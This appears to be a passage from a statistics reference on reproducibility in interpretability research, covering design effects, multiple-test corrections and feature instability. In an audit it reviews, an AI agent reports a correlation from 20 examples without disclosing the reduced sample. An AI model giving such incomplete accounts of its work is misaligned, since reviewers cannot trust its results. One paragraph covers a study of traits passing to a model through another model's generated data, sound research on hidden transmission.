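| 70 | 217 | Any | 0.11 |

The design effect can't exceed the number of tokens in a document, so with 200-token documents any score above 67 survives. The limit is lower for smaller clusters. Some of Nadaf's prompts contributed two or three rows each, which limits the design effect to 3. For a single planned test, a row-level score above 3.4 would survive even if each prompt's rows were exact copies.

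Of the three invented features described earlier, a score of 10 would survive for the comma feature (ρ = 0.002) but not for the cat or French feature. Measurements from outside interpretability suggest that the limit of 0.017 is hard to meet. *GEMCo* (2026), which assigns categories to stretches of text in counselling conversations, found correlations of 0.031 to 0.040 within a conversation. A feature with a ρ in that range would need a token-level score of about 13 to 14. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses per prompt, its 2,400 responses were equivalent to only 407 independent ones.

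The rule applies to comparisons between documents, such as complaints versus other letters. For paired comparisons, such as two models answering the same prompts, a design effect would correct in the wrong direction, as *Who Gets Named* points out. The rule also assumes that the feature fires in enough documents for a normal approximation to work. A result that fails the rule may still be true, but the reported score doesn't establish it.

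### Four published results

The ranking of reasoning features by Ma and colleagues would easily survive. They used one value per text from 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary ones, and kept only features with a standardised difference of at least 0.3 and a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of at most 0.01. In their weakest configuration, the selected features had an average difference of 0.68, which is about 15 standard errors with samples this large. For a dictionary of 24,576 features, their correction would require about 5.1 standard errors. A feature with the average difference would therefore survive a design effect of nearly 9, roughly the effect of including every text nine times. Many of the selected features nonetheless turned out to respond to a few words, which casts doubt on their interpretation as reasoning features even though their association with reasoning texts is secure.

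Wu's ablation study needs no adjustment for correlated tokens, because he calculated each feature's standard error from one contrast per text sequence. He counted a feature as supported if its score was above 1.96 in the predicted direction, but did not adjust this threshold for testing 405 features. About 10 of the 405 would pass by chance, and about 182 passed. Roughly 6% of the supported features are therefore probably false, close to the rate that Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% would allow. His conclusion about the overall share of supported features survives, but a claim about one particular feature would need a score of about 3.7.

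*SAEExplainer* (2026) has a weaker result. It presents a method for describing features in words and compares the descriptions with GPT-5's on three measures. Redrawing the held-out features 10,000 times gave p-values of 0.0014, 0.0464 and 0.0584, and the paper counts the first two as significant. Under Holm's correction, the second p-value has to be below 0.025, so only the first result remains significant. The redrawing also treats features as independent, although near-copies in a dictionary probably get similar descriptions and similar scores. Even without a correction for multiple tests, the second result is only 1.99 standard errors from zero, so a design effect of 1.04 would make it non-significant. The first would remain significant under Holm with a design effect of up to about 1.8.

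*Anatomy of Post-Training* groups prompts and responses into clusters by content and calculates a z-score for each pair of a prompt cluster and a response cluster. The z-score formula, which treats every example as independent, is not enough to determine whether the paper's claims would survive. To apply the rule, a reader would also need the number of pairs, which determines c, and the correlation between examples that share a source. If a paper reports only its top features and some passages on which they fire, the reader lacks the score too.

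### What audits of practice have found

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on reporting. It applies an evaluation system built on Anthropic's Claude Code to 30 interpretability projects. The system reads each project's report, runs its code and fills in a checklist. Ten of the projects were published work by human researchers. AI agents produced the other 20, of which ten replicated known results and ten answered open questions.

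Projects failed the significance check more often than any other consistency check. To pass, a project had to give error bars, confidence intervals or tests for its key results and explain what variation they captured. All 20 agent-generated projects and four of the ten human ones failed, or 80% overall. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times and required a project to pass every time, but a majority vote gave the same failure rate. On most consistency checks, human experts using the same checklist agreed with the system at least 90% of the time.

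The 80% is better read as the share of these projects whose key results a reader can't properly judge, and ten human projects are too few to estimate that share for the field. It doesn't give a survival rate, because the check only covers whether a project reports uncertainty. A project could pass with a clearly explained standard error based on pooled tokens, or fail despite having an effect large enough to survive any correction. Only 6.7% of the projects failed a separate check on whether their effects were clearly larger than trivial.

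An error bar would have helped interpret one of the reproduction failures. Using only the first 20 examples, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the full model's. The evaluation system got 0.72 and flagged the gap. If this was an ordinary correlation across examples, the 95% interval for 0.66 would run from about 0.31 to 0.85, so the two results are consistent. The agent was still at fault for not disclosing the smaller sample.

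Other audits cover whether papers state what their conclusions depend on. In the audit described earlier, Noël found that most of the ablation papers he checked did not specify which token they had used. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for the assumptions under which an experiment would support a causal claim. For example, an ablation study may depend on the assumption that no backup component takes over when the researcher removes the one under study.

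None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on the assumptions behind causal claims, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure of success, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and say the counts don't estimate how common the problem is.

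Their follow-up with 30 papers adds little. Two people coded those papers from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were almost certain to find no dedicated section, even if the main text had one. The coders also often disagreed about how much a paper had disclosed (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.26). The conceptual point doesn't depend on these counts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that ablating a circuit can show that it affects behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that the behaviour is located only there.

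### Two significant results that disappeared

Outside interpretability, *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), a study of AI code review, applies both corrections to the same data. It compared four ways of finding a planted defect in eight pieces of code, running each method three times on each piece. A method with two passes over the code found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 for a single pass. Another two-pass method found it in 18 runs, compared with 9 for an external tool.

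| Comparison | 24 independent runs | Holm only | Clustered by piece of code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 against 14 | 0.017 | 0.068 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 18 against 9 | 0.019 | 0.068 | 0.109 | 0.33 |

Neither result remains statistically significant after a Holm correction for the four comparisons. Clustering the p-values, with a permutation test that keeps the three runs on each piece of code together, also removes the significance of both results on its own. Repeating a run added little information, because in 21 of the 32 combinations of code and method the defect turned up in all three runs or in none.

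In the first comparison, five pieces of code favoured the two-pass method and none favoured the single pass, so the p-value was 0.0625, and repeating the runs could not have lowered it. Kwon concludes that the design was too small to detect an effect, which is different from finding no effect, and estimates that a better study would need 12 to 25 pieces of code. Results also varied widely between runs. Two methods with identical first-round prompts found the defect in 15 and 20 of 24 first rounds.

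Outside interpretability, small effects were usually the ones that lost significance. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used clustered standard errors to recalculate the results of a study of political bias in language models. Large effects of ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not. *TokEval* (2026), which compares tokenizers, found that clustering multiplied standard errors by 1.05 to 2.77. A token-level score of 10 would still pass the Bonferroni threshold used here if its standard error grew by a factor of up to 2.1.

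A correction can also discard real effects. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), 11 of 60 tests were significant at the 5% level, and two remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 60 tests, so several of the nine that the correction removed may well be real.

### Large interventions on independent prompts

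The safest claims in interpretability are probably those about interventions with large effects on many separately drawn prompts. The researcher usually names the component before the test, so there are few comparisons to correct for. Running each prompt with and without the intervention also removes much of the noise.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) tested 224 registered claims about mechanisms this way and certified 220 of them. Applying e-BH to the whole set kept all 220 at a false discovery rate of 5.1%. Because nearly every claim passed, e-BH required an e-value of only about 20 for each, no more than a single claim would need at the 5% level. To select just 10 features out of 24,576, e-BH at 5% would require an e-value of about 49,000 for each. As with Asiaee's certificates, the guarantee covers only the kind of prompts tested.

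A claim about where in the model a behaviour happens is much less secure than a claim that an intervention changes the behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran 7,561 defensible versions of a circuit analysis on the same model and task, and sorted the resulting claims by the circuit's size and the layers it occupied. Two randomly chosen versions disagreed 73% of the time, far above the 20% limit the study had set in advance.

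Some of those disagreements are mild, since two circuits of different sizes in the same layers count as different claims. But 48% of the analyses placed the circuit in early layers and 44% in late ones, so about 42% of pairs contradict each other outright. This rate depends on which analyses count as defensible. The disagreement is consistent with the instability that Méloux and colleagues found when they changed the settings of a circuit search. Collecting more prompts would not fix it.

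### Feature rankings

Both of the faults described at the start of this reference can affect rankings, and some rankings mostly reflect something other than the behaviour of interest. When Guo and colleagues pooled prompts within a task, most of a typical probe coefficient came from differences between prompts with different answers and lengths. They avoided this by comparing only prompts with the same answer and length. Rankings can also change when a researcher generates new prompts, as in the audit of GPT-2's failures, where the top feature ranked first in only one of five runs.

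The feature may also not exist in another dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B using different random seeds, which set the starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result with smaller dictionaries. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%.

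The two studies differ in model, dictionary size and matching rule, so the gap between 30% and 75% has no single obvious cause. Even 75% may be too high for an independent replication, because the 96 dictionaries were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Another laboratory would probably use different text as well.

More training reduced the share of features that almost never reappeared, but the share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens. The unstable features from one dictionary together span nearly the same directions as those from another, so different runs seem to divide the same region of activation space in different ways. A claim about that region could therefore replicate even when a claim about an individual unstable feature can't.

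A dictionary can score well on benchmarks even when few of its features match those of a dictionary trained on more data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of dictionary, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet the dictionaries trained on less data reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, and their best single feature predicted concepts about as accurately.

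This undermines the inference from "this dictionary has a complaint feature" to "the model has a complaint feature", but not claims about one public dictionary. Finding a similar direction in dictionaries trained with a few other seeds would support the inference, and checking for one takes little work. The same check also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which automated interpretability scores often fail to do.

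Researchers often use those scores to decide which features to study. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a feature keeps its score when it is evaluated on a different random set of example passages. The paper measured this with an intraclass correlation, treating each feature as a cluster and its repeated scores as observations. A high value is desirable here because it means that scores reflect differences between features.

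The correlation for detection, in which a language model uses the description to pick out passages where the feature fires, was 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B. The correlation for simulation, in which the language model predicts the feature's activation at every token, was about zero on both. The ten best features from one draw often overlapped with the ten best from another no more than expected by chance.

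Averaging over several draws would help. If draws are independent, the average of k scores has a reliability of kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). Detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus to reach 0.75, the level van der Ben and colleagues call good. For simulation, there is no reason in these estimates to expect any number of draws to be enough.

### Small differences between dictionaries

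Many papers report that a new type of sparse autoencoder scores slightly better than an existing one. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the type of dictionary accounted for less than 7% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, while the random draw of passages accounted for 59%. The two types that differed most on simulation were 0.44 standard deviations apart, but they differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether marked tokens match the description.

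They conclude that researchers can't reliably attribute such differences to the dictionaries. This is convincing for comparisons between papers, but somewhat too strong for averages within one paper. Noise from sampling passages largely cancels when a researcher averages over 250 features, and using the same corpus and prompts for both dictionaries removes other differences. Comparisons between papers lack these safeguards. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the corpus, a wider spread than many reported improvements.

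Such a paper also needs several training runs of each dictionary type. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is a good example. It trained 13 dictionaries of each type and compared them with a permutation test over runs. It also used separate pilot runs to choose a key setting, and labelled as exploratory the comparisons it designed after seeing earlier results. With only three runs of each type, a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.1.

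Conclusions about what features do can also depend on the dictionary. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matched 474 features that respond to the same token in two families of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, then compared the number of layers in which each feature seemed necessary. The families agreed to within two layers 93% of the time for code and mathematics tokens, but only 29% of the time for function words such as "the" or "of".

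### Rare features

Claims about rare features are the most likely to fail. Ten letters, as in the cat feature example, are too few for a reliable clustered standard error or for a permutation test with a Bonferroni correction, and the survival rule doesn't help either.

Rare features are also less likely to appear in another dictionary. In the study by Gerasimov and colleagues, unstable features, which almost never reappeared, fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, which nearly always did. Removing a set of unstable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

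A feature's description gives some indication of whether the feature is stable. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone. A rare feature for a broad concept may therefore be more trustworthy than its frequency suggests, but the researcher still needs to find more documents in which it fires.

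### Replication instead of p-values

Some researchers would reply that exploratory work needs replication more than p-values. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, think it was good for a new field to start free-form, before anyone knew what good practice looked like. They now want minimal standards, which researchers would develop through replications, negative results and reviews that continue after publication.

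Their main example is a pair of peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right and that their methods made them impossible to compare. Smaller p-values in the first two would not have revealed this. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly prefer a repeated cycle of testing and revision to a fixed checklist. They would look for whatever stays the same across seeds, tasks and model sizes, even if individual features change.

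*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) applies the reply in a neighbouring field. It tests whether a model picks up a trait from training data generated by another model with that trait. The study doesn't correct for testing many versions of each trait, because it treats each version as one replication of a general claim and makes no separate claim about any of them. This is reasonable as long as the study reports every version, including the failures. The five training runs per version all use the same generated data, so their agreement doesn't show whether other data would give the same result. The number of versions is therefore more informative than the number of runs.

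Replication can replace a correction for multiple tests, but not document-level standard errors. Suppose again that none of the 24,576 features has a real effect. About 1,229 will reach the 5% level by chance. About 31 of those will be significant in the same direction in a second sample of new documents, and probably none or one will be significant again in a third. If each analysis pools tokens, about 3,800 of the 13,600 false discoveries in the earlier example will be significant in the same direction in the second sample, and more than 1,000 will remain after the third.
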